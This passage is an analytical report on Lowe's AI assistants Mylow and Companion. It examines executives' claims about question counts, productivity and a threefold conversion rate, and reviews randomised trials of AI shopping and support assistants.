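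This fits OpenAI's account of who uses Companion at Lowe's. New associates have the most to gain, but an experienced plumbing associate is also a novice when a customer asks about grass seed. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also found the largest gains on moderately rare problems, which an agent seldom sees but which appear often enough in the software's training data. On a sales floor, those would be questions about another department.

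The study gives less support to the satisfaction figure. Customers became more polite to agents who had the assistant and asked for a manager less often, but their survey ratings of the company did not change significantly. The assistant made staff much more productive, but the study, which was designed to detect its effects, didn't find the kind of improvement in satisfaction that Ellison reports.

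A later experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni and colleagues worked with the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which randomly assigned after-sales chat agents to work with or without an AI assistant that diagnosed the problem with a customer's order and suggested a solution. Agents with the assistant worked faster and got better customer ratings, and those who had performed worst beforehand gained the most. Because the assignment was random, these gains can't be explained by conscientious agents choosing to use the tool. The result makes a two-point gain at Lowe's plausible, but doesn't show that it happened.

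Both studies covered people who type at a screen all day, with assistants that read customers' messages and offered help unasked. An associate at Lowe's has to decide to consult Companion, describe the problem to it and read the answer while the customer waits. Most of the job is also physical work, such as stocking shelves, cutting lumber and mixing paint. A tool that the average employee consulted 17 times in a year is therefore unlikely to raise productivity by 15%.

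### Training, jobs and pay

One of Companion's original aims was to get new employees up to speed faster. As evidence that it does, Ellison cites a store visit he made with McFarland in spring 2026. An associate who had been there for less than a month gave them a full demonstration of the tool and explained how it had helped him settle into a complicated business. This is weak evidence, because employees don't usually criticize a company's software to its visiting chief executive. Lowe's would have better evidence in its own records, such as how soon new staff can work alone in a department or how many leave in the first six months, but it hasn't given figures like these with the anecdote.

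Associates could learn from Companion rather than just rely on it. At the software company, agents who had worked with the assistant stayed faster than they had been before using it, even during an outage, so they had evidently learned something. An associate who has looked up hose bibs four times will probably remember the answer the fifth time, though one who reads each answer aloud without thinking about it may not. Lowe's could find out which is more common by checking whether associates stop asking the same questions.

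Ellison has been open about wanting AI to change jobs as well as improve service. When an analyst asked him in May 2026 about AI and productivity, mainly in the company's internal systems, he said AI would create "great productivity possibilities for us as we look at redesigning jobs" and at what AI agents could do "independent of positions", according to LSEG. He added that it was making associates much more effective in their existing jobs. He named no jobs that would be cut and gave no timetable. He was talking about the whole company, including its software engineers, for whom he claimed a double-digit productivity gain, so it would be a mistake to read the remark as a plan for the sales floor.

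McFarland said in November 2025 that the stores' plans for 2026 included AI tools that would improve service "while also driving labor productivity". Labor productivity can rise because the same staff serve more customers or because fewer staff serve as many. When he reported a saving in August 2026, he attributed it to moving staff to a single communications portal, which he said had resulted in "real payroll productivity", according to LSEG StreetEvents. He said of Companion only that it gives associates confidence and lets them answer faster and spend more time with customers.

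Companion may not appear among the payroll savings because it saves each employee so little time. If each of the 5 million questions in its first year saved five minutes, the total would be about 417,000 hours, or less than an hour and a half for each of 300,000 employees. Even if every question saved about 85 minutes, as in Vance's hose bib example, the total would be around 7 million hours, the work of some 3,500 full-time employees, or about 1% of the workforce. The real saving must be much closer to the lower figure. It also comes a few minutes at a time, which a manager can't easily turn into a shorter shift.

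This could change if associates used Companion every day, or if Lowe's decided that it no longer needed an expert in each department. The second possibility is more serious for staff. A store that relies on Companion to answer plumbing questions might not replace its plumbing specialist when she retires. Customers would then depend on generalists, who are less able to spot a wrong answer. Lowe's has an incentive to do this, but nothing in Ellison's or McFarland's remarks suggests that it intends to, and both regularly describe knowledgeable associates as the company's advantage.

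The company's headcount can't show whether store staffing has fallen, because a figure as round as 300,000 could hide a change of several thousand. Lowe's also gained employees from the two businesses it bought in 2025, which would mask any reduction in the stores. Some associates' work is changing for reasons unrelated to Companion. Under HomeCare+, a subscription that Lowe's introduced in March 2026, trained store associates visit customers' homes twice a year for jobs such as changing air filters and flushing water heaters, Customer Experience Dive reports.

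Studies of AI's effect on the wider labour market have produced different results. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, including customer support, to official records of their pay and hours. It found no significant effect on either through 2024. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used US payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employers may therefore hire fewer beginners even though beginners can gain the most from an AI tool. Both studies use data from before Lowe's had used Companion for long, and sales-floor work is harder to automate than answering a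 support line.

It is unclear whether Companion has affected anyone's pay at Lowe's. It could raise wages by helping associates answer questions in every department, but it could also make ten years of experience less valuable if any new recruit with a handheld can do the same. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond raise a related problem: the software company's best agents supplied the answers that its assistant learned from and got no extra pay for it. Ellison said in November 2025 that every interaction with Lowe's assistants feeds the company's own models and improves their accuracy. Associates mostly give Companion questions, which reveal less expertise than a good agent's replies. If Lowe's began asking its veteran plumbers and electricians to correct the answers, which would make the tool safer, they would have a stronger case for being paid for that contribution.

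## What the 25 million questions count

Between November 2025 and August 2026, Lowe's executives gave investors five counts, including the 5 million questions that associates had asked Companion by May 2026. Some are monthly rates and others are running totals, and they don't all cover the same people.

| Date of call | Speaker | Who asked | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Ellison | Customers and associates | Nearly 1 million a month |
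| 20 May 2026 | Ellison | Customers | Over 1 million a month |
| 20 May 2026 | McFarland | Associates | More than 5 million since May 2025 |
| 20 May 2026 | Ellison | Customers and associates | Roughly 2 million a month |
| 19 August 2026 | Ellison | Customers and associates | Over 25 million since March 2025 |

Digital Commerce 360 and Customer Experience Dive both reported the November figure, and the others come from the transcripts on Lowe's website. Ellison gave the combined figure for May near the end of the call, while answering a question about AI in the company's internal systems. It is the only figure from that call that covers the same people as the November and August figures.

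Ellison gave no count of Mylow questions in his opening remarks on the February 2026 call (Lowe's, 2026). The 24/7 Wall St. report on the 18 November 2026 results included no new count, so the August total seems to be the latest. Lowe's may update it at a conference for analysts and investors scheduled for 9 December 2026 in New York.

### How fast the number grew

Mylow had been available to customers for about 17.5 months when Ellison announced the total. The 25 million questions average 1.4 million a month, but use was lower at first.

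If the two assistants never handled more than 1 million questions a month before the November 2025 call, they would have handled at most 8.5 million in those first 8.5 months. That would leave at least 16.5 million for the following nine months, or about 1.8 million a month, so average monthly use would have risen by at least 80%.

The true increase may be larger, because use probably didn't start at 1 million a month. Companion didn't exist for the first two months, and Mylow worked only in a web browser at launch. If use climbed steadily from zero to 1 million a month by November, the first 8.5 months would have produced about 4.3 million questions, and the next nine would have averaged 2.3 million a month. But the increase would be smaller if use peaked above 1 million in the summer of 2025 and had fallen back by November.

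Ellison's figure of roughly 2 million a month in May 2026 fits this range. It doesn't settle what happened over the summer, though, as two made-up histories show:

- Use doubles to 2 million a month straight after the November call and stays there. The total reaches 20.5 million by the May call, which leaves 4.5 million for the last three months, or 1.5 million a month. Use has fallen.
- Use climbs steadily to 1 million a month by November and then to 2 million by May. The total reaches about 13.3 million by the May call, which leaves 11.7 million for the last three months, or 3.9 million a month. Use has nearly doubled.

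Both histories end at 25 million. A running total can't fall, so Lowe's could have promoted the figure in either case. McFarland said in August that more associates were using Companion every day, which is evidence against a fall in staff use, but he gave no number. Ellison gave no monthly rate for customers.

### Who asked most of them

The August total doesn't separate customers from associates, but the May figures make it very likely that customers asked most of the questions. In May, according to LSEG, customers were asking over 1 million of the roughly 2 million questions a month, which leaves about 1 million at most for associates. Associates had asked a little over 5 million in all by then. To reach half of the August total, they would have needed to ask about 7.5 million more in three months. That is 2.5 million a month, more than customers and associates together were asking in May.

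If associates had kept asking 1 million questions a month, they would have asked about 8 million by August, roughly a third of the total. Their actual share could be lower, because they averaged only about 400,000 a month over Companion's first year. They were probably asking more than that by May, though. Otherwise customers must have been asking about 1.6 million a month, which Ellison would have been oddly modest to describe as "over 1 million."

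### Why it grew

Ellison said in May that adoption of Mylow had "scaled meaningfully". Growing adoption is the simplest explanation and probably partly right, since by then customers alone were asking more questions than customers and associates together had six months earlier. But several other things changed over the same period.

Lowe's website had more visitors, but that would explain only a small part of an 80% increase in questions, even if visits grew as fast as online sales, which rose by about 15.5% in each of the two quarters before the August call. Purchases don't explain the increase either, because the number across the whole business fell on a comparable basis by 0.9% in the first of those quarters and 2.1% in the second, according to LSEG StreetEvents and LSEG.

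Seasonal demand can't easily explain the higher average, because the first 8.5 months ran from March to November 2025 and included a whole spring and summer, while the following nine months included a winter. It could explain why the assistants were used more in May than in November, since spring is the busiest time of year for Lowe's, when people buy mulch, plants and patio furniture.

Lowe's also made the assistants easier to find and use. By late 2025 Mylow was in the mobile app, which Ellison said in February was the most popular free shopping app in Apple's US store on Black Friday. By November 2026 Mylow was in the app's main navigation bar. If Lowe's put it there before August, that could have led to a lot of questions from people who had never noticed it. Associates got voice and Spanish features, which may have encouraged them to ask more.

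Finally, Lowe's may have changed what it counts. By February 2026 it had introduced another assistant, Pro Companion, which helps sales staff prepare for conversations with contractors. Ellison didn't say whether the total includes its questions. He also spoke of "questions" in November and August but "inquiries" in May, when he gave the monthly figures. People often use the two words interchangeably, but if an inquiry is a whole conversation and a question is a single message, 2 million inquiries could contain 5 million questions, and the May and August figures wouldn't be comparable.

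Lowe's hasn't published how much each of these causes contributed to the increase. There is no sign that it changed its method, but it hasn't described the method either.

### How large 25 million is

Lowe's said in its results for the last quarter of fiscal 2025 that it serves about 16 million customer transactions a week. Over the 76 weeks from Mylow's launch to the August call, that comes to about 1.2 billion transactions in its stores and online. The assistants therefore handled about 2 questions for every 100 transactions. At the May rate of 2 million questions a month, the ratio would be about 3 per 100.

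This doesn't mean that 2% of purchases involved an assistant, because one purchase can follow several questions and many questions lead to no purchase. Most of the transactions also took place in stores, where customers may have already known what they wanted.

Online orders are a fairer comparison for the customer version. Digital Commerce 360 projected that Lowe's would sell $12.17 billion online in 2025. If the average online order is about as large as the average purchase, roughly $108, Lowe's would receive about 113 million online orders a year, or 9.4 million a month. A million customer questions a month would then be about 11 for every 100 online orders. Online orders may well be larger than average, which would mean fewer orders and a higher ratio. But most visits to a shop's website end without an order, so there would be far fewer questions per visit than per order.

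So people do use Mylow, but it is not the usual way to shop at Lowe's. Even if the loyalty programme's 30 million members had asked all 25 million questions, they would have averaged less than one each in nearly a year and a half.

Associates ask Companion far fewer questions than the one per associate per day that Godbole described to OpenAI, which would come to 300,000 a day. In the first year they asked about 13,000 a day, or 4% of that. Even at 1 million a month, the most the May figures allow, they would have asked about 33,000 a day, or 11%. Not everyone works every day, so a realistic target would be lower, but the gap would still be wide.

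### What counts as a question

Ellison has used the 25 million figure without saying whether it counts every message or only the first message in each conversation. A customer with a dripping faucet might send Mylow four messages, asking how to fix it, replying that it has a single handle, asking which cartridge fits, and asking whether the nearest store has one. If Lowe's counts every message, and four per conversation is typical, the 25 million questions came from about 6 million conversations. If it counts only first messages, they came from 25 million.

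Mylow suggests follow-up questions, which customers can presumably tap instead of typing, and Lowe's may count each tap as a question. That wouldn't be dishonest, since the customer did want the answer, but it would let Lowe's raise the count by redesigning the page, for example by showing four suggestions after each reply instead of two.

The count doesn't show how many people have used the assistants. Twenty-five million questions could come from 12 million people who asked about two each, which would suggest that many people tried Mylow and few came back. They could also come from 2.5 million people who asked ten each, which would suggest that a smaller group found it worth returning to. Lowe's presumably knows which is the case, at least for customers who sign in.

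Some of the questions aren't about home improvement. Ellison said in November 2025 that they ranged from product specifications and project know-how to "the status of a customer order", Digital Commerce 360 reports. Someone who asks where their washing machine is has already bought it and could check a tracking page instead. Answering such questions is convenient for customers and may save Lowe's a phone call, but it isn't the expert advice that Lowe's advertises Mylow as giving. Ellison gave no breakdown, so order tracking could be a small or large share of the total.

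It is also unclear whether the total includes the Mylow queries that, according to Joe Cano, return no results. Ellison said in August that Mylow had "supported" the questions, which might mean that it answered them or only that it received them. If unanswered questions count, both customers and associates raise the total each time they rephrase one.

The 25 million questions are counted whether or not the answers were right. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that 400 associates in 14 stores were testing an AI tool on their handheld devices, apparently a forerunner of Companion. Lowe's said the tool answered questions with 80% accuracy, and Godbole wanted 85% to 90%. At 80%, 5 million of the 25 million answers would be wrong, and at 90%, 2.5 million. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the real number is probably lower, though customers also ask harder questions as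 they come to trust a tool. Lowe's gave an accuracy figure for a small trial, and an updated one would be more useful now that the assistants answer millions of questions.

Ellison gave another measure of volume in November 2025, when he said OpenAI had recognised Lowe's for using 100 billion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. If the two assistants had used all of them on 8.5 million questions, each question would have taken about 12,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article. That is high but possible, because a grounded assistant reads looked-up passages before it replies. However, Lowe's also uses AI to write and review software, and Ellison presented the milestone as a sign of adoption across the whole company. The token figure is therefore compatible with the question count but can't confirm it, and it doesn't show whether the answers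 were good.

Lowe's could make the count more useful, without revealing much to competitors, by publishing the number of people who use Mylow each month, the share who give up or rephrase their question, and the share who return with a second project. The last figure would be the most informative, because returning customers know whether their first repair held.

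## What a threefold conversion rate can show

Lowe's threefold figure is a conversion ratio, the conversion rate of Mylow users divided by that of non-users. As a formula, with P for probability and the upright bar for "among visitors who", it is

P(buy | used Mylow) ÷ P(buy | did not use Mylow) = 3

Lowe's can calculate the threefold conversion rate from its website's records by sorting visitors into those who used Mylow and those who didn't, then counting the buyers in each group. To learn whether Mylow causes sales, it would also need to know how many Mylow users would have bought without the tool. The records can't contain that number, because each shopper either used Mylow on a visit or didn't.

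The ratio is the product of two quantities:

conversion ratio = causal effect × selection effect

The causal effect is the rate at which Mylow users buy, divided by the rate at which those same people would have bought without it. The selection effect is that hypothetical rate divided by the non-users' rate, so it measures how different the groups were to begin with. Multiplying the two effects gives the users' rate divided by the non-users' rate. The hypothetical rate cancels out, so nobody can recover it from that ratio alone.

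A ratio of 3 could be the product of a causal effect of 3 and a selection effect of 1, which would mean Mylow triples its users' chance of buying. The causal effect could also be 1 and the selection effect 3, which would mean Mylow does nothing, or they could be 1.5 and 2. They could even be 0.75 and 4, which would mean Mylow prevents a quarter of the purchases its users would otherwise have made.

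Stephanie Harris, who runs the marketing agency PartnerCentric, gave a similar warning after Lowe's reported its results in November 2026. According to Digital Commerce 360, she said the comparison doesn't prove that Mylow caused the whole difference.

### Why Mylow users might buy more anyway

If Lowe's compares all its visitors, the Mylow users will include people who ask which cartridge fits a dripping faucet and will probably buy one somewhere that week. The non-users will include people looking up a store's opening hours, who have no reason to open Mylow and don't plan to buy anything online.

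Joe Cano of Lowe's has described Mylow's users in a similar way, telling Retail TouchPoints that they ask how to do a project, not which refrigerator is best, and "that means they're a higher-spend customer". He meant this as a reason to help them, and he was talking about how much they spend, not how often they buy, but he still acknowledged that Mylow attracts a particular kind of shopper.

Longer visits can produce a similar gap. Suppose that on each page a visitor has a 1-in-200 chance of opening Mylow and an independent 1-in-200 chance of buying something. A fifth of visits last for 20 pages and the rest for two. The chance of opening Mylow at some point is about 9.5% on a long visit and 1% on a short one, and the chance of buying is the same. Mylow users then convert at 7.0% and non-users at 2.6%, a ratio of 2.7, even though opening Mylow doesn't affect whether anyone buys.

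Lowe's could reduce this problem by comparing visits of similar length, but couldn't eliminate it, because Mylow may change how long people stay. Cano says assistants save customers from searching through "pages and pages of product". If so, a ten-page visit with Mylow might be equivalent to a twenty-page visit without it.

The purchase can also come before the question, for example when a customer asks about the status of an order. If Lowe's counts as converted everyone who used Mylow and bought something in the same month, that includes a customer who orders a washing machine on Monday and asks Mylow on Thursday where it is. Lowe's could avoid this by counting only purchases that follow a question, and it may well do so.

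Limiting Mylow to loyalty members for at least part of 2025 probably widened the gap too. In November 2025, Ellison said that members shop twice as often as non-members and spend over 50% more, according to Customer Experience Dive. Those figures also have a selection problem, since people with a lot of work to do on a house have the most reason to join.

Membership alone wouldn't explain a ratio of three, though. Suppose members are twice as likely as other visitors to buy online, and half of the people who don't use Mylow are members. Even if every Mylow user were a member, Mylow users would then convert at only 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 times the non-users' rate. That is well below even the "more than double" that Ellison reported in 2025, so something else must have contributed, such as keener shoppers, longer visits or Mylow itself.

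### A ratio of three with no effect

An assistant's users could convert at three times the rate of other visitors solely because keen shoppers are more likely to use it. For example, an online shop might have 100,000 visitors and an assistant that changes nobody's behaviour. Of the visitors, 20% are keen and buy at a rate of 10%, while the other 80% are browsing and buy at a rate of 1%. In this example, 13% of the keen visitors use the assistant, but only 1% of the browsers do.

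| Group | Visitors | Purchases | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 2,600 | 260 | 10% |
| Browsing users | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| All users | 3,400 | 268 | 7.9% |
| Keen non-users | 17,400 | 1,740 | 10% |
| Browsing non-users | 79,200 | 792 | 1% |
| All non-users | 96,600 | 2,532 | 2.6% |

Users convert at 268 ÷ 3,400 = 7.9% and non-users at 2,532 ÷ 96,600 = 2.6%, a ratio of 3.0. But the shop would make the same 2,800 total sales with the assistant switched off, so the assistant's incremental sales, the ones that wouldn't have happened without it, are zero.

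The gap arises because keen visitors make up 76% of the users but only 18% of the non-users. Within each type of visitor, users and non-users buy at the same rate. A retailer that could tell the two types apart would see that the assistant had no effect on purchases, but keenness doesn't appear in a website's records, so the retailer has to guess at it from things like past orders and search terms.

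Keen visitors in this shop are 13 times as likely as browsers to open the assistant, but the gap can be much smaller if visitors differ more in how likely they are to buy. Suppose only 10% of visitors are keen but they buy at 20%, while the rest buy at 0.5%. If 5% of the keen visitors and 1% of the others use the assistant, a fivefold difference, its users convert at 3.1 times the rate of non-users. A real shop's traffic may well be this uneven, because it includes people who leave after one page as well as people who arrive with a part number.

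The ratio also depends very little on how many people use the assistant, so Lowe's could report a high ratio even if few customers used Mylow. If only a tenth as many people of each type had used it in the original example, the ratio would still have been 2.8.

### The case for a real effect

Mylow could plausibly turn some visitors into buyers. A customer who wants to hang shelves on a plaster wall may be ready to spend $20 on anchors but afraid of choosing the wrong ones. Mylow can remove that doubt by explaining which kind holds in plaster. It can also help people find the right part when they would have given up after a keyword search.

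Mylow can also complete a customer's shopping list, which should mostly make orders larger rather than raise the conversion rate. A customer who buys a cartridge counts as one conversion, and so does a customer who buys a cartridge, a wrench and plumber's tape. A fuller list raises the rate only when people would otherwise have put off the whole purchase because they didn't know what else the job needed. The threefold figure doesn't measure any increase in order size.

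Convenience may also help, since customers who buy through Mylow don't have to note down a product's name and search for it again. Cano's team also adds how-to content on common unanswered questions, such as how to paint cabinets, which should mean fewer customers leave without an answer.

Selection could even make Mylow's effect look smaller than it is. People who need advice are often beginners, and some will decide the job is beyond them. Someone planning a new kitchen may ask questions for months before buying a cabinet. If such people make up much of Mylow's audience, then without Mylow they would have bought less often than other visitors, and its causal effect would be larger than threefold.

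The invented shop's figures are as consistent with the assistant having a large effect as with it having none. Suppose the 3,400 users were no keener to buy than anyone else and opened the assistant more or less by chance. Without it, they would have made about 89 purchases, at the non-users' rate of 2.6%. They made 268, so the assistant would have caused 179 of them and raised the shop's total sales by 6.8%.

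The shop's records would be identical in both cases, with the same number of visitors, users and purchases. The difference lies entirely in what the users would have done without the assistant:

| Causal effect | Selection effect | Users' purchases without the assistant | Users' purchases with it | Incremental purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 89 | 268 | 179 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 179 | 268 | 89 |
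| 1 | 3 | 268 | 268 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 357 | 268 | −89 |

An assistant could lose sales by confusing people who were about to buy, or by giving them good advice, such as telling them they only need to tighten a nut.

Mylow seems unlikely to have caused all of the threefold difference, or none of it. People who ask about a product usually want it, so selection almost certainly explains some of the difference. For Mylow to explain all of it, its users would have to have been no keener to buy than other visitors, including those only checking the opening hours. An effect of exactly zero is also hard to believe, because many home repairs stall for lack of a simple answer. The ratio doesn't show where the effect lies in the wide range between these extremes.

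The conversion rate of the whole website is a somewhat better guide to Mylow's effect. Selection only sorts the same buyers into different groups, so it can't raise the overall rate. If Mylow persuades people to buy, that rate should rise as more visitors use it.

The overall conversion rate has risen. Ellison said in November 2026 that online growth was coming from "improved traffic and conversion", according to Digital Commerce 360. But Lowe's has also improved the site in other ways. In May 2026 its head of merchandising, William Boltz, said a paint colour visualiser, better product information and an easier checkout had raised conversion in the paint category, according to LSEG. These changes help people who never open Mylow, so the overall rate could have risen without it.

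### From "more than double" to triple

Ellison said in November 2025 that the conversion rate "more than doubles" with Mylow. A few months later, Retail TouchPoints gave the figure as "2X" in its interview with Cano. Ellison didn't mention Mylow in his opening remarks on the February call, according to the transcript published by Lowe's. In May he said the conversion rate for Mylow users was triple that of non-users.

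The increase may be smaller than it sounds. "More than double" could describe any ratio above 2, although a company would probably have described 2.9 as "nearly triple". Ellison may also have rounded the later figure up.

He repeated the May sentence almost word for word in August, according to the LSEG StreetEvents transcript, but his interpretation became firmer. In May he described the figure as "suggesting" that a well-designed assistant can drive purchases, and in August as "reinforcing" that idea. Lowe's may have measured the ratio again and found no change, or it may have reused the earlier result, in which case the August figure added no new evidence.

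Mylow may have improved between November and May. Ellison told analysts in May that the system was learning from the questions it received, and that "it's getting smarter, it's getting better". Lowe's had also introduced voice for customers earlier than planned because so many people were talking to ChatGPT and similar assistants. More accurate answers and an easier way to ask could both have led to more purchases.

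A change in who used Mylow could have raised the ratio just as much. In the invented shop, suppose that only 5% of keen visitors and 1% of browsers had used the assistant in November. Its 1,800 users would have made 108 purchases, a rate of 6.0%, compared with 2.7% for everyone else, so the ratio would have been 2.2. If keen visitors' use had then risen to 13% by May while browsers' use stayed at 1%, the number of users would have nearly doubled and the ratio would have reached 3.0, even though the assistant caused no sales.

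A better assistant could produce the same increase without attracting anyone new. If the 1,800 November users came back in May and made 148 purchases instead of 108, the ratio would also be 3.0, and the assistant would have caused 40 extra sales. The growth in questions during those months doesn't show which happened at Lowe's, because people use a tool more both when it improves and when it becomes easier to find.

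There is reason to think the mix changed. Lowe's made Mylow available in its mobile app, and people who install a shop's app are probably more committed customers than people who arrive from a web search. The partnership with Google may have had the opposite effect, by letting people ask Mylow questions before they reached the Lowe's site. The seasons differed too. Ellison's November figure probably came from the summer and autumn, and his May figure from early spring, when many customers have a garden to plant and less time to browse.

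Free delivery may have raised the ratio without any change to Mylow or its users. Early in 2026, Lowe's began offering loyalty members free same-day delivery on purchases over $25. If Mylow users were still more likely than non-users to be members, the offer would have raised their conversion rate more.

Use of Mylow seems to have levelled off since then. Digital Commerce 360 reports 1 million questions a month from the November call, and Ellison put it at over 1 million inquiries a month in May 2026. If the same sort of people kept using it, one would expect a roughly steady ratio in August, whatever effect Mylow has on conversion.

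### What Lowe's has not published

No analyst on the May or August call asked how Lowe's had calculated the ratio. To interpret it, an outsider would need several things that Lowe's hasn't published:

- The conversion rates of users and non-users. If they are 3% and 1%, Mylow can account for at most about two extra buyers per 100 users, unless its users would have bought less often than other visitors without it. If they are 15% and 5%, the limit is ten.
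- The share of visitors who use Mylow. A large effect on 1% of visitors could produce fewer sales than a small effect on 20%.
- The time window, and what counts as use. Lowe's might count purchases made in the same visit, or within a week or a month. It might count anyone who opens the chat as a user, or only those who ask a question. Someone who opens it by accident is probably less likely to buy than someone who types out a problem.
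- Purchases made later in a store. Boltz said in May that appliance customers can research online, talk to an associate in a store and then pay wherever they like. If Mylow sends people to a store with a list, an online conversion rate misses those sales. But it also misses non-users who look up an aisle number on the app and pay at the till, and if there are many of them, the published ratio is too high. Mylow could also move a purchase from the store to the website, which would count as an online conversion without adding to total sales.
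- Order size. Cano's remark about higher-spend customers suggests that Mylow users place larger orders, but he gave no figure.
- Returns. If Mylow recommends the wrong cartridge, the customer may buy it, take it back and order another. Depending on the method, Lowe's could count that as two conversions, although the customer needed only one part. A high return rate among Mylow users would also be a warning about the quality of its advice.
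- A randomised comparison, in which chance decides which visitors can use Mylow. The two groups would then be about equally keen, so a difference in their purchases would show what Mylow had caused. Lowe's controls who sees the chat button on its own website, so it could run such a test without asking customers to do anything, and it may already have done so privately.

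## What controlled experiments find about shopping assistants

Lowe's could find out how much Mylow adds to sales by showing the chat button to a random half of its website's visitors and hiding it from the rest. Other online sellers have run trials like this and mostly found that AI assistants increase sales, but by far less than a factor of three.

### From an offer to an effect on users

A fair comparison includes everyone in both halves, even visitors who saw the button and ignored it. Leaving them out would mean comparing keen shoppers with everyone else again. Statisticians call the difference between the two complete halves the intention-to-treat effect, which measures how offering the assistant changes total sales.

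That difference is usually small, since most visitors never open an assistant. To get the effect on people who used it because the retailer offered it, the retailer divides the difference in purchases by the difference in use:

effect on users = [P(buy | offered) − P(buy | not offered)] ÷ [P(use | offered) − P(use | not offered)]

Suppose the invented shop from the previous section shows its assistant to 100,000 visitors and hides it from another 100,000. In the first group, 3,400 people use the assistant, and the whole group makes 2,800 purchases. The second group makes 2,711. The conversion rates are 2.800% and 2.711%, a difference of 0.089 percentage points. Dividing that difference by 3.4%, the share of the first group that uses the assistant, gives 2.6 percentage points.

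Of the shop's users, 7.9% bought, so about 5.3% would have bought without the assistant. The assistant made them 1.5 times as likely to buy, though they converted at three times the rate of non-users. The remaining factor of 2 is selection, meaning that users were already about twice as likely to buy as non-users. The shop couldn't have worked this out without the second group.

The division is valid only if the offer changes purchases solely by getting people to use the assistant. A greeting that covers the price could distort the result by annoying visitors who never answer it, and a chat button could do so by reassuring people who never press it. The offer must also not discourage anyone from using the assistant, and one visitor's treatment must not affect another's purchases, as it would if one group used the assistant to buy the last few washing machines before the other group could.

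Keeping the groups apart is hard. A customer might see Mylow on her phone and then order on a laptop that the website treats as a new visitor. People in the group without the button might still reach Mylow through Google, under the partnership that Joe Cano described. The formula accounts for this by dividing by the difference in Mylow use between the groups, but the result then excludes people who would have found Mylow without the button.

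Chance also affects the result. With 100,000 visitors in each group, it could easily move the difference by 143 purchases in either direction, so the shop couldn't tell a gain of 89 from no gain. With a million in each group, the shop could estimate the effect on users to be between about 1.3 and 4 percentage points. Lowe's receives perhaps 9 million online orders a month, so it could recruit that many visitors within days.

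A trial needn't delay a launch for long. *Generative AI in Action* reports that Alibaba spent four weeks testing an assistant for its after-sales staff and gave it to all of them the day after the test ended.

### A chatbot compared with no answer

The best evidence on shopping comes from a large online marketplace that sells to customers in more than 100 countries. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised trials that the marketplace ran in 2023 and 2024. The paper doesn't name the company. Two of the researchers were consultants to it at the time, and a third was an employee.

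The trial most relevant to Mylow ran in September and October 2023 and covered 44,614 shoppers who contacted the marketplace with a question before buying. About two-thirds got a chatbot that could discuss product features, prices, availability and delivery at any hour and in many languages. The others got an automatic message saying customer service was unavailable, which was the company's usual response to such questions about goods it sold itself.

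The chatbot raised the share of shoppers who bought something from about 6.0% to 7.3%, a relative increase of 21.7% (95% confidence interval roughly 14% to 30%). Spending per shopper rose by 16.3%, or 27 cents.

The trial randomly assigned people only after they had asked for help, so its result is already an effect on users and the division is unnecessary. This design also explains how a trial with fewer than 50,000 people could detect an effect that would take millions of ordinary visitors to find.

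One weakness is that shoppers who are told nobody can help them may leave in annoyance, which would make any chatbot look good. The marketplace therefore also compared the chatbot with human agents. Sales were 3.7% higher with the chatbot and conversion was 1.0% lower, but both differences could be due to chance. Most of the chatbot's benefit seems to have come from answering the question at all.

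The largest gain came when human agents took over questions the chatbot couldn't resolve. Sales were then 25% higher than with no service and 11.5% higher than with human agents alone, although the second result was borderline.

The marketplace tested other uses of generative AI on much larger groups. The ranges below follow from the standard errors that Fang and colleagues report.

| Use of AI | Length of trial | Number randomised | What the comparison group got | Change in sales (95% range) |
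|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-sale chatbot | Two months, 2023 | 44,614 shoppers | Message that service was unavailable | +16.3% (+5% to +28%) |
| Rewriting search queries | Nine days in each of three languages, 2024 | 1.8 million shoppers | Basic translation | +2.9% (+0.1% to +5.7%) |
| Product descriptions | One week in each of five languages, 2023 | 4.8 million shoppers | Human-written text, if any | +2.1% (+0.4% to +3.7%) |
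| Push messages | One day, 2023 | 13.7 million shoppers | Human-written messages | +1.6% (−4.8% to +8.0%) |
| Titles of Google ads | Twelve days, 2024 | 1.2 million products | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% (−12.5% to +3.4%) |

The last two trials that measured sales found no clear effect. The AI-written ad titles got 7.7% fewer views and 10.3% fewer clicks, and these drops are very unlikely to be due to chance. Fang and colleagues suspect that the model, which wasn't tuned for advertising, dropped words that attract shoppers, such as "New Arrival". The remaining two trials, on disputed payments and chat translation, didn't measure sales.

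In the English-language part of that trial, the new product descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products whose original description had fewer than 50 words, and hardly changed sales of the others. Together with the chatbot results, this suggests that AI helps most when shoppers would otherwise have little or no information.

### Assistants offered to every shopper

Lowe's shows the Mylow button to shoppers who haven't asked for help, so trials that offer an assistant to everyone are closer to its situation. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*, studied an assistant on an Asian platform where presenters sell products in live video. Thousands of people may watch at once, so a presenter can't answer most of their questions. The assistant appeared as an icon that waved and offered to help when it recognised a common question in the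 comments. Viewers could also open a private conversation with it.

For five days in February 2021, 132,199 consumers were randomly assigned to see or not see the assistant's icon. Those who could see it placed 3.00% more orders and spent 10.95% more than those who could not, and both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. They did not click on more products or add more to their carts, so the assistant seems to have helped people decide about products they had already found. It predates ChatGPT, and a current model would probably give better answers.

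Dividing viewers by whether they used the assistant can mislead, because its waving icon can interrupt people who never tap it. In a follow-up experiment with 150 participants, people who watched a video that included the assistant felt better informed but also more interrupted. Part of the assistant's effect may therefore have been on non-users.

A much larger trial reports bigger gains, but there are reasons to doubt it. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a sales assistant called Javo on 100 websites, including some that sell furniture and garden tools, from May to September 2026. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, human chat (on some sites), or no assistant. Compared with no assistant, Javo raised conversion by 8.0% (95% range 4.1% to 11.9%) and revenue per visitor by 10.0% (5.1% to 14.9%). About 8% of visitors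 used Javo.

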